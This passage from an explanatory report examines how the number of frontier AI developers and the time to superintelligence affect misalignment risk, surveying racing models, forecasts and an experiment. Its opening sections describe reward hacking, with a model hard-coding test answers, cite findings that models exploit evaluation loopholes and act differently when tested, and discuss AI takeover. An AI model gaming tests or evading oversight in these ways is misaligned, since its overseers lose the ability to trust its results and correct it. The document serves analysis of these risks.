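# How the number of AI developers and the time to superintelligence affect the risk of misalignment

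## The two variables and the outcome they are meant to affect

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to. Many researchers worry that such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people would then be unable to stop it. How likely this is may depend on how many organisations are building the most capable systems and how long they take to reach superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether more developers or more time would raise or lower the risk. Competition may lead developers to skimp on safety, but it also gives them rivals who could catch their mistakes. More time may allow more safety research, or it may only allow dangerous methods to spread.

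### Misalignment and misaligned outcomes

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write a modern model's goals into it directly. They set tasks, score the model's attempts, and run an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters) to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The model develops whatever tendencies earned high scores, whether or not the developers intended them.

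Suppose a company wants a model that writes working software. It trains the model on thousands of programming problems, each with automatic tests, and awards a point for every test the program passes. On one problem the model finds no real solution, but the tests check only ten inputs, so it writes a program that stores the ten expected answers and prints them. That program earns full marks, just as a real solution would, so the training algorithm strengthens whatever inside the model produced the trick. After enough repetitions, the company has a model that is good at passing tests, which usually looks the same as being good at programming.

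Researchers call this reward hacking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

A program that prints ten memorised answers does little harm, because a customer complains and the company writes better tests. That remedy depends on people noticing the fault and being able to correct it, and both get harder as systems become more capable than the people who check them. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping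 a superintelligence under control.

A misaligned outcome is a large and lasting loss of human control or welfare caused by one or more misaligned AI systems. The most discussed version is an AI takeover. In a Toronto lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

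Deliberate misuse falls outside the definition. If a criminal orders an obedient system to attack a power grid, the system is doing what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, with malicious use in one category and loss of control in another. The distinction matters here because more providers almost certainly means more people in a position to misuse AI, but whether it also means more misalignment is much less obvious.

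### What "number of providers" can mean

Depending on what one counts, the world has anywhere from two providers of advanced AI to nearly two billion.

The narrowest useful way to count AI developers is to include only frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the best current level. Each decides for itself what to reward in training, how long to test and when to release, so each could independently produce a misaligned system. This is normally the relevant count when people ask whether one developer is safer than several. A field with one dominant developer or system is called unipolar, and a field with several of comparable strength is called multipolar.

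Many more firms sell access to models that others trained. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) noted that one of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's own developer service handled at the end of March. A hundred more such firms would make AI cheaper and might weaken the safeguards around it, but they would not add any newly trained models.

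Most of these firms depend on open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A single release therefore lets many more people retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release.

Countries matter because governments can bind only the companies within their reach. Two countries with ten developers between them may find it easier to agree on rules than ten countries with one each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that since 2022, 72% of the computing power behind AI has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

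The last option is to count running copies of models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once, or almost two billion agents on cheaper models. Copies of one model are poor candidates for independent actors because they share parameters, and therefore any flaw that training left in them. A world with a single developer could still have a hundred million copies, so anyone who argues that a larger number of AI actors makes the world safer has to specify whether they are counting developers or copies.

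### The field at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead. Their order depends on the measure used, and the leads are small enough to change hands within weeks. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks.

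A second group of developers trails these three and mostly publishes its models' weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both gaps grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Several earlier flagship open-weight models released since 2024 also trailed by roughly two to six months at launch.

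Other measures give longer lags. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch also gave six models eleven tasks from its own office work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind the closed models handled best. An open-weight model may therefore be somewhat less capable than a closed model with the same index score. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind the best existing system is longer than outsiders can measure.

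Under a strict definition, there are three frontier developers. Including any developer within six months of the best public model adds Moonshot and Amazon, with Z.ai a borderline case. The field looks narrower when measured by revenue. Stewart put the combined AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, and Cloutier and colleagues describe an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

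### Timeline and takeoff

The timeline is the time from now until superintelligence, whereas the takeoff period is the time between AI that can automate AI research and AI that surpasses all human experts. Takeoff is the last part of the timeline, so a five-year takeoff cannot fit into a three-year timeline unless it has already begun.

With a short timeline and a fast takeoff, AI could take over AI research in 2027, for example, and superintelligence would follow within months. Developers would have to rely on the safety methods they already have. A three-month lead, which today means a few points on an index, might then be decisive, because the leader could reach superintelligence before anyone caught up, turning a multipolar field unipolar within months.

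A short timeline with a slow takeoff might also start in 2027, but the need for chips, experiments and factories would slow progress, so AI would not surpass every expert until 2031. Takeoff would make up nearly the whole timeline. People would live for years alongside systems that do most research, and would see accidents while there was still time to respond. Rivals a few months behind would remain competitive.

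A long timeline could end in a fast takeoff if progress stalled for perhaps fifteen years, until somebody found a missing idea that let existing computers reach superintelligence in weeks. Safety researchers would have had plenty of time, but they would have spent it on systems unlike the one that became superintelligent.

If the timeline is long and the takeoff slow, AI gradually automates research during the 2030s and superintelligence arrives in the 2040s. This allows the most time for research and law-making, and for new developers to enter.

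Forecasters seldom treat the time until takeoff and the length of takeoff as independent, since whatever slows research tends to lengthen both. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which takeoff, measured from the full automation of coding, spans the year 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at that rate takeoff would start later and last longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

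By November the group's forecast had moved in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028, which would mean a short timeline with a fast takeoff. The forecast changed mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large was under 4% in even the most aggressive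 version of the group's own model, and the group could not settle why the model had failed. The forecast could change again, since it moved this far largely because of one uncertain estimate.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reported that in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. Earlier that year he had said three to five. AGI falls short of superintelligence, so a timeline to superintelligence adds some or all of the takeoff period to his dates.

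Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He told Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow.

Not all the evidence fits dates this early. In November, Hong (2026) tested the two top models and four others on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In February, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. But the faster forecasts have the better track record. Todd (2026) compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress, while company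 leaders had expected slightly too much.

Comparing any of these dates requires attention to what each source means by terms such as AGI. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both suggested that AGI was already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither offered a definition or a test.

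### Two comparisons

The conditional risk, *R*(*n*, *T*), is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds superintelligence, when there are *n* frontier developers and the timeline is *T* years. The question about competition is how *R*(1, *T*) compares with *R*(6, *T*), where superintelligence arrives on the same date but there are more developers. The question about time is how *R*(3, 4) compares with *R*(3, 15), where the same three developers have eleven more years. Anyone making either comparison should also hold the length of takeoff fixed or state how it changes.

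In practice, neither variable will change while the other stays fixed, because each affects the other. Adding developers may shorten *T* by making rivals hurry, but it could also lengthen *T* by splitting scarce chips and talent among more of them. A longer *T* also gives more developers time to enter. Stewart reported that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs a billion dollars to run today would cost about six million in two years, and many more organisations could afford it.

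Theft can change the number of developers even faster. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. A developer with security this weak may lose its lead to someone else if it slows down. Some events would also change both variables at once. A discovery that made superintelligence cheap to build would bring it sooner and increase the number of developers. If disaster followed, observers could not tell whether the larger number of developers or the shorter time had caused it.

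The answer depends on which risk is measured as well as on which variable changes. The chance of catastrophe within a given decade is roughly the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that decade multiplied by the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if it is built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone developer has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years and a conditional risk of 30%. The decade's risk is then 15%. Suppose instead that six developers compete, which raises the chance of success to 90%, and that they check one another well enough to cut the conditional risk to 20%. The decade's risk rises to 18%, even though superintelligence is less likely to cause a catastrophe if it is built.

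Delay can lower the risk within the decade while raising the total risk. Suppose a slowdown cuts those six developers' chance of building superintelligence within the decade from 90% to 30%, but the technology leaks to careless newcomers and the conditional risk doubles from 20% to 40%. The decade's risk falls from 18% to 12%. But if somebody eventually builds superintelligence in either case, the total risk doubles, and most of it falls on people living after the decade ends.

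Published estimates mix risk per period with conditional risk. Christiano's risk of a takeover in the next year is nearer 10% than 1%, and it allows for the possibility that developers slow down. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year assumes that they do not. Because the two figures describe different scenarios, dividing one by the other to get a conditional risk of 30% is not valid. He puts the year's risk at significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed, so if a takeover requires superintelligence, the conditional risk in that scenario must be well above 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure has no time limit, so it is closer to a conditional risk and does not contradict the 10% in Constantin's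 headline.

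## How rivalry changes what each developer spends on safety

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to make its models more capable. Another three months of testing may let a rival release first. Rivalry becomes a race when each developer gains from finishing first and can finish sooner by doing less safety work. Much of the argument that competition raises the conditional risk, *R*(*n*, *T*), depends on this trade-off between safety and speed, which philosophers and economists have studied since 2013 in a series of small mathematical models. In most of these models, adding a second developer makes catastrophe more likely, but the effect of adding a third, fourth or fifth differs from model to model.

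### A race that only one team can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because nobody runs their systems.

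A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to it, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader takes as much safety as it can without losing its place:

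*s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When the enmity between teams is *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead builds an AI with a 30% chance of being safe. With half the enmity, the same lead gives a 60% chance.

The average risk depends on the average lead. If *n* points fall at random on a line of length 1, they cut it into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of those pieces. When μ and *e* both equal 1, the winner's safety is simply its lead, so the average disaster risk is

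1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

That comes to 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. The paper's general formula, 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no greater than *e*, gives the same figures. Extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the leader's margin, because a leader that is barely ahead can take very few precautions without being overtaken. The lead among today's frontier developers can change within weeks, so the case where teams are close together is the relevant one.

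The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on settings that nobody has measured. Setting μ to 1 means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If skill counts for three times as much (μ = 3), the formula gives 30% for two teams and 54% for five. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect.

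Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, the risk drops from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five, so five teams with enmity 0.5 are about as dangerous as two with enmity 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows one way to reduce enmity, in which every team promises to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the teams pledge half the prize and value those causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the same pledge cuts enmity by only three-eighths.

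Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning *se* more than a rival's win at the same safety level. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/*n*, or 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk grows with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win and so expects less harm from its own cut, while the cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

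If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the risk at μ = *e* = 1 is *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as with full information. Armstrong and colleagues stress that information is dangerous, and in their model total ignorance is never worse than knowledge. But more information does not always mean more risk, contrary to what their abstract suggests. With two teams and μ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nobody's capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when each knows everyone's.

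The one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger also arises when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But five teams are safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to 5%.

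Real developers fall somewhere between these cases. They can read one another's benchmark scores, but not the scores of models that rivals keep private.

A bigger limitation is that the model assumes developers can always choose complete safety. A team with no rivals would choose it, since it has nobody to beat, and its risk would be zero. If Christiano is right to doubt the current methods of control, no developer can achieve complete safety today, however much it spends. The model therefore describes the risk that rivalry adds and leaves out any risk that would remain with a single patient developer.

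### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms split a fixed pool of industry resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Both effects raise the risk within any given decade.

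A simplified contest shows why smaller firms might favour speed over safety. Suppose a firm's chance of coming first equals its share of the industry's total effort on speed. If one of two equal firms raises its effort by 10%, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a proportional gain of about a twentieth. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a gain of nearly a tenth. A lone firm gains nothing. If only the winner's safety matters, a firm that is less likely to win also benefits less from extra care, so the relevant measure is the proportional gain, which grows with the number of firms.

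In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, meaning that the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, outweigh the possible gains, but firms still race. In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of getting there first is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If competition pushes the risk to 40%, the expected value falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a sensible firm would rather that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it at the same 40% risk, the firm gets no prize and still faces the catastrophe, which has an expected value of −8, so the firm keeps racing.

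In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda also argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives spend billions on building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may sincerely want rules that bind everybody, because they relieve the pressure to match its rivals. This behaviour fits the model, but firms that want rules to keep newcomers out would also behave this way.

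More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the conditional risk changes direction at the critical number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to spend on safety as well as speed, but they intensify competition when there are many. A government that rationed computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if there were few enough firms, and the right policy for today's three frontier developers depends on which side of the critical number they are on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower can benefit too, since its rivals' best response is to slow down as well.

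This result depends on entrants dividing a fixed pool of resources. An entrant does this when it hires away a leader's researchers and outbids it for chips. But an entrant that brings new money and builds new chip factories enlarges the pool, so its rivals don't necessarily have less to spend on safety. The result also depends on safety and speed drawing on the same budget, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do.

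### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anybody down

One might expect developers to become more careful as the possible catastrophe gets bigger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race they do not. Two rivals each decide when to deploy AGI. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and worth *V*, and in the main case the leader takes all of it. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss *D*. The payoffs are

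leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *pV* exceeds *I*, or equivalently when *V* exceeds *I*/*p*. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *pV* exceeds *I* plus that expected loss, which means *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

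With *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *p* = 0.8, the first threshold is 12.5 and the second is 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather be the leader. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, where rational developers deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

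This gets worse when a developer trusts its own methods more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%. By its own estimate, deploying first would then lower the chance of catastrophe as well as win the prize, so its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it also comes to believe that the catastrophe would be twice as bad, the threshold falls to zero, and it would deploy a worthless system just to keep the rival's off the market. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe makes the developer more eager to deploy first. The argument matters in practice because several AI companies justify their place at the frontier by saying they are more careful than their rivals.

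The cancellation depends on the developer expecting a rival to deploy if it waits. Tan compares deploying now with a rival deploying now, at the same level of safety. If the rival would also wait, both have time to make the system safer, and *D* returns to the calculation. Tan contrasts the cancellation with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model rivals are deciding whether to begin a race, whereas Tan's rivals already assume the others will accelerate. Which model fits better depends on whether a developer can observe its rivals slowing down. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable proof that nobody else can deploy for a long time would weigh the catastrophe again, much as a leader with a large Δ can take precautions in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

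Tan analyzes only two rivals but expects the basic result to hold with more, because the shared loss cancels out of the comparison between any pair. On that view, the important change is from one developer to two. A smaller prize for winning would reduce the pressure to rush. If the follower in the example above were guaranteed 40% of the value, neither rival would rush until AGI was worth 62.5, the same value at which a planner who counted both rivals' losses would deploy.

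### When any developer can cause the catastrophe

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts with the atomic bomb. In 1942, some of the physicists working on it feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, whichever side had built the bomb. The paper's conclusion about the number of developers conflicts with that of a paper Polborn co-wrote a year later.

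Each of *N* developers decides how tightly to restrain its technology. For AI, this could mean limiting how much a system may do without human approval. Looser restraint makes the product more competitive, but if even one developer exceeds a danger level that nobody knows in advance, all of them suffer the catastrophe. The risk therefore depends entirely on the least restrained developer.

No developer therefore has a reason to be more careful than the most reckless one. Holding back further would lose it customers without making the world any safer, so in equilibrium every developer adopts the standard of the one keenest to win. The outcome would be the same whether one of six companies was careless or all six were.

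To see what numbers do, suppose all *N* developers are equally loose and the keenest considers loosening by another 1%. Let α be the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a better product improves the odds of winning, and let π be the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe. Loosening by 1% raises the developer's chance of winning by α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, each worth π. Against that, a catastrophe would cost it 1 plus the prize it could otherwise expect, π/*N*. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the temptation to loosen:

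α × (*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)).

The developers stop loosening safety when the odds of survival fall fast enough to offset this temptation. The table gives the term without α, so larger numbers mean a more reckless equilibrium.

| Prize relative to catastrophe (π) | 2 developers | 3 developers | 4 developers | 6 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.119 |
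| 2 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.521 |

When π is below 1, two developers is the worst number, and each additional developer improves the outcome. At π = 1, two and three are equally bad. The worst number is three at π = 2 and four at π = 10. It is six only if π is between 19 and 29.

Polborn calculates the risk of catastrophe that this temptation creates, assuming that risk rises in proportion to looseness. With π = 0.1 and a mildly decisive contest (α = 3), the risk is 6.7% with two developers and 3.9% with six. If the contest is ten times as decisive, the risk is 42% with two and 29% with six. A lone developer would stay at the completely safe level. In these examples, making the contest more decisive raises the risk far more than going from two developers to six lowers it. If the contest is decisive enough, every developer abandons all restraint,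 however small the prize.

The earlier contest, in which a firm raised its effort by 10%, helps to explain why Polborn's result is the opposite. The extra effort raised the firm's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points when there were two firms, but by only 0.9 when there were ten. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this smaller gain does not make teams more careful, because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and its chance of winning also shrinks as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, a careless developer faces the whole catastrophe even if it was never likely to win. Adding rivals therefore reduces what a developer gains from recklessness while most of the harm it risks remains, so developers become more careful.

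Polborn regards it as a mild assumption that π, the value of the prize relative to the developer's loss from a catastrophe, is below 1. A developer with π = 1 would accept even odds of winning the prize or causing the catastrophe, and at π = 2 it would accept a two-in-three chance of catastrophe. The assumption is surely reasonable for human extinction, but less so for a disaster that people survive, because a company can lose no more than it owns and the public bears the rest. The company might well value the prize at several times its own share of the loss, and three or four developers would then be worse than two.

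Two other assumptions in the model make a large field look safer than it may be. First, Polborn assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by all of them is always an equilibrium too, because restraint achieves nothing once another developer has abandoned it, and six companies in several countries may find it harder than two to settle on the safest one. Second, he gives every developer the same unknown danger level, so ten equally lax developers are as likely to cause a catastrophe as one. If their systems could fail separately, each new developer would add its own risk, and total risk would fall only if its arrival increased everyone's restraint enough to outweigh that.

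### Rushing ahead or waiting for someone else to go first

The models described so far end if a catastrophe occurs. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models accidents from which the world recovers and firms can learn. Two firms have each developed an AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it first and release it later. An unsafe system causes an accident as soon as it is released, and its maker then pays damages and withdraws it.

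Take a case with round numbers. Each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. A safe system that has the market to itself earns 1 per period, and an accident costs its maker 10, or half that if the two firms share the market. Testing takes one period and always finds the fault. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps 90% of the market when the other arrives. The formulas in the paper then give these expected profits:

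| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.495 | 0.171 |
| Firm releases now | 0.719 | 0.445 |

Each firm would earn more if both tested first (0.495) than if both released now (0.445). But a firm earns more by releasing now whatever its rival does, so both skip the test, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

If an early start secures only 60% of the market, the pressure to rush weakens. Each firm tests if it expects the other to test, and rushes if it expects the other to rush. Either pattern can persist, and the one in which both rush is called a race driven by fear of missing out. At 55%, neither firm is tempted to rush, so both test. The technology and the number of firms are the same in each case, so the size of the first mover's advantage decides the outcome.

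Competition can also make firms too slow to release their systems. If two systems share the same training methods and data, they probably share the same faults, so a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. When testing is unreliable, this information is valuable, and each firm may wait for the other to release first. Sometimes neither releases early, although their combined profit would be higher if both did. But similarity also makes it more likely that both systems are safe, which gives a firm more reason to release early and capture the market before its competitor arrives.

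In the model of Choi and colleagues, which effect prevails depends on how dangerous the technology is. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting too long, and at high enough risk neither firm releases early, whether they compete or not. Tan, by contrast, finds that danger does not deter any developer. The results differ because a firm that stays off the market avoids the damages in Choi and colleagues' model, while in Tan's the follower suffers as much as the leader.

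The incentive to wait and learn from a rival's deployment is a poor safeguard against an AI takeover. Choi and colleagues point out that early deployment yields no useful information if the firm cannot withdraw the technology afterwards. A developer can learn from a rival's faulty coding assistant, but if a rival's superintelligence escapes control, it may be too late to apply the lesson. The incentive should matter more during a slow takeoff, when developers can learn from accidents with weaker systems first.

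Their analysis of a single firm also qualifies the comparison between one developer and several. Even without rivals, a monopolist releases its system too early if it bears too little of the harm from an accident. Suppose an accident costs society 100 and the firm 10, and customers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns. Society then gains twice what the firm does, so the firm makes the socially best choice only if it bears half the harm, or 50. Since it bears only 10, it is too willing to take the risk.

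### Tracing the conclusions to the assumptions

Polborn agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that adding a second developer raises the risk, but they disagree about adding a third. At μ = *e* = 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of 67% for two teams and 75% for three. In Polborn's example with a highly decisive contest, the risk is 42% for two developers and 39% for three.

Which assumption fits better depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is so fast that the first superintelligence far surpasses every other system, only its maker's precautions matter, and the assumption that one winner decides everything is nearly right. In a slow takeoff, several developers would run similarly powerful systems for years, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Polborn's assumption and his advice to worry most about the least careful developer fit that case better.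 But a slow takeoff also tends to make a small lead less decisive, which lowers the competitive pressure in all five models.

| Model | What happens as rivals are added | Who can cause the disaster | Are resources fixed? | How decisive is a lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Risk rises with each team, except where teams know only their own strength and skill matters far more than cutting corners | Only the winner | No shared budget; precautions cost speed | The winner takes the prize, and enmity sets how bad losing is |
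| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Conditional risk rises, and past a critical number firms race at a negative expected value | The firm that reaches AGI first | Yes, one pool for the whole industry | Very; being first carries an enormous reward |
| Tan | Two rivals deploy too early; more rivals should not change this | Whoever deploys first, with the loss falling on all alike | No shared budget; safety improves with waiting | Completely, unless the follower gets a share |
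| Polborn | A second developer raises the risk; further ones lower it if the prize is worth less than the catastrophe costs | Any developer, so the least restrained sets the risk | No budget; loosening restraint is free | Varies; if high enough, everyone drops all restraint |
| Choi and colleagues | Two firms may rush, or may both wait to learn from each other | Any firm with an unsafe product, which pays damages for its own accidents | No budget; firms learn about safety from tests or a rival's release | Varies; the first mover keeps between half and all of the later market |

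## What experiments and company conduct show about competitive pressure

The models of racing developers depend on assumptions about how people respond to rivals. One recent experiment tested how human players respond. AI companies have also written down how they expect to respond, in the safety policies they publish and revise.

### A race between pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people on an online platform to play rival companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player in a pair chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player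 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

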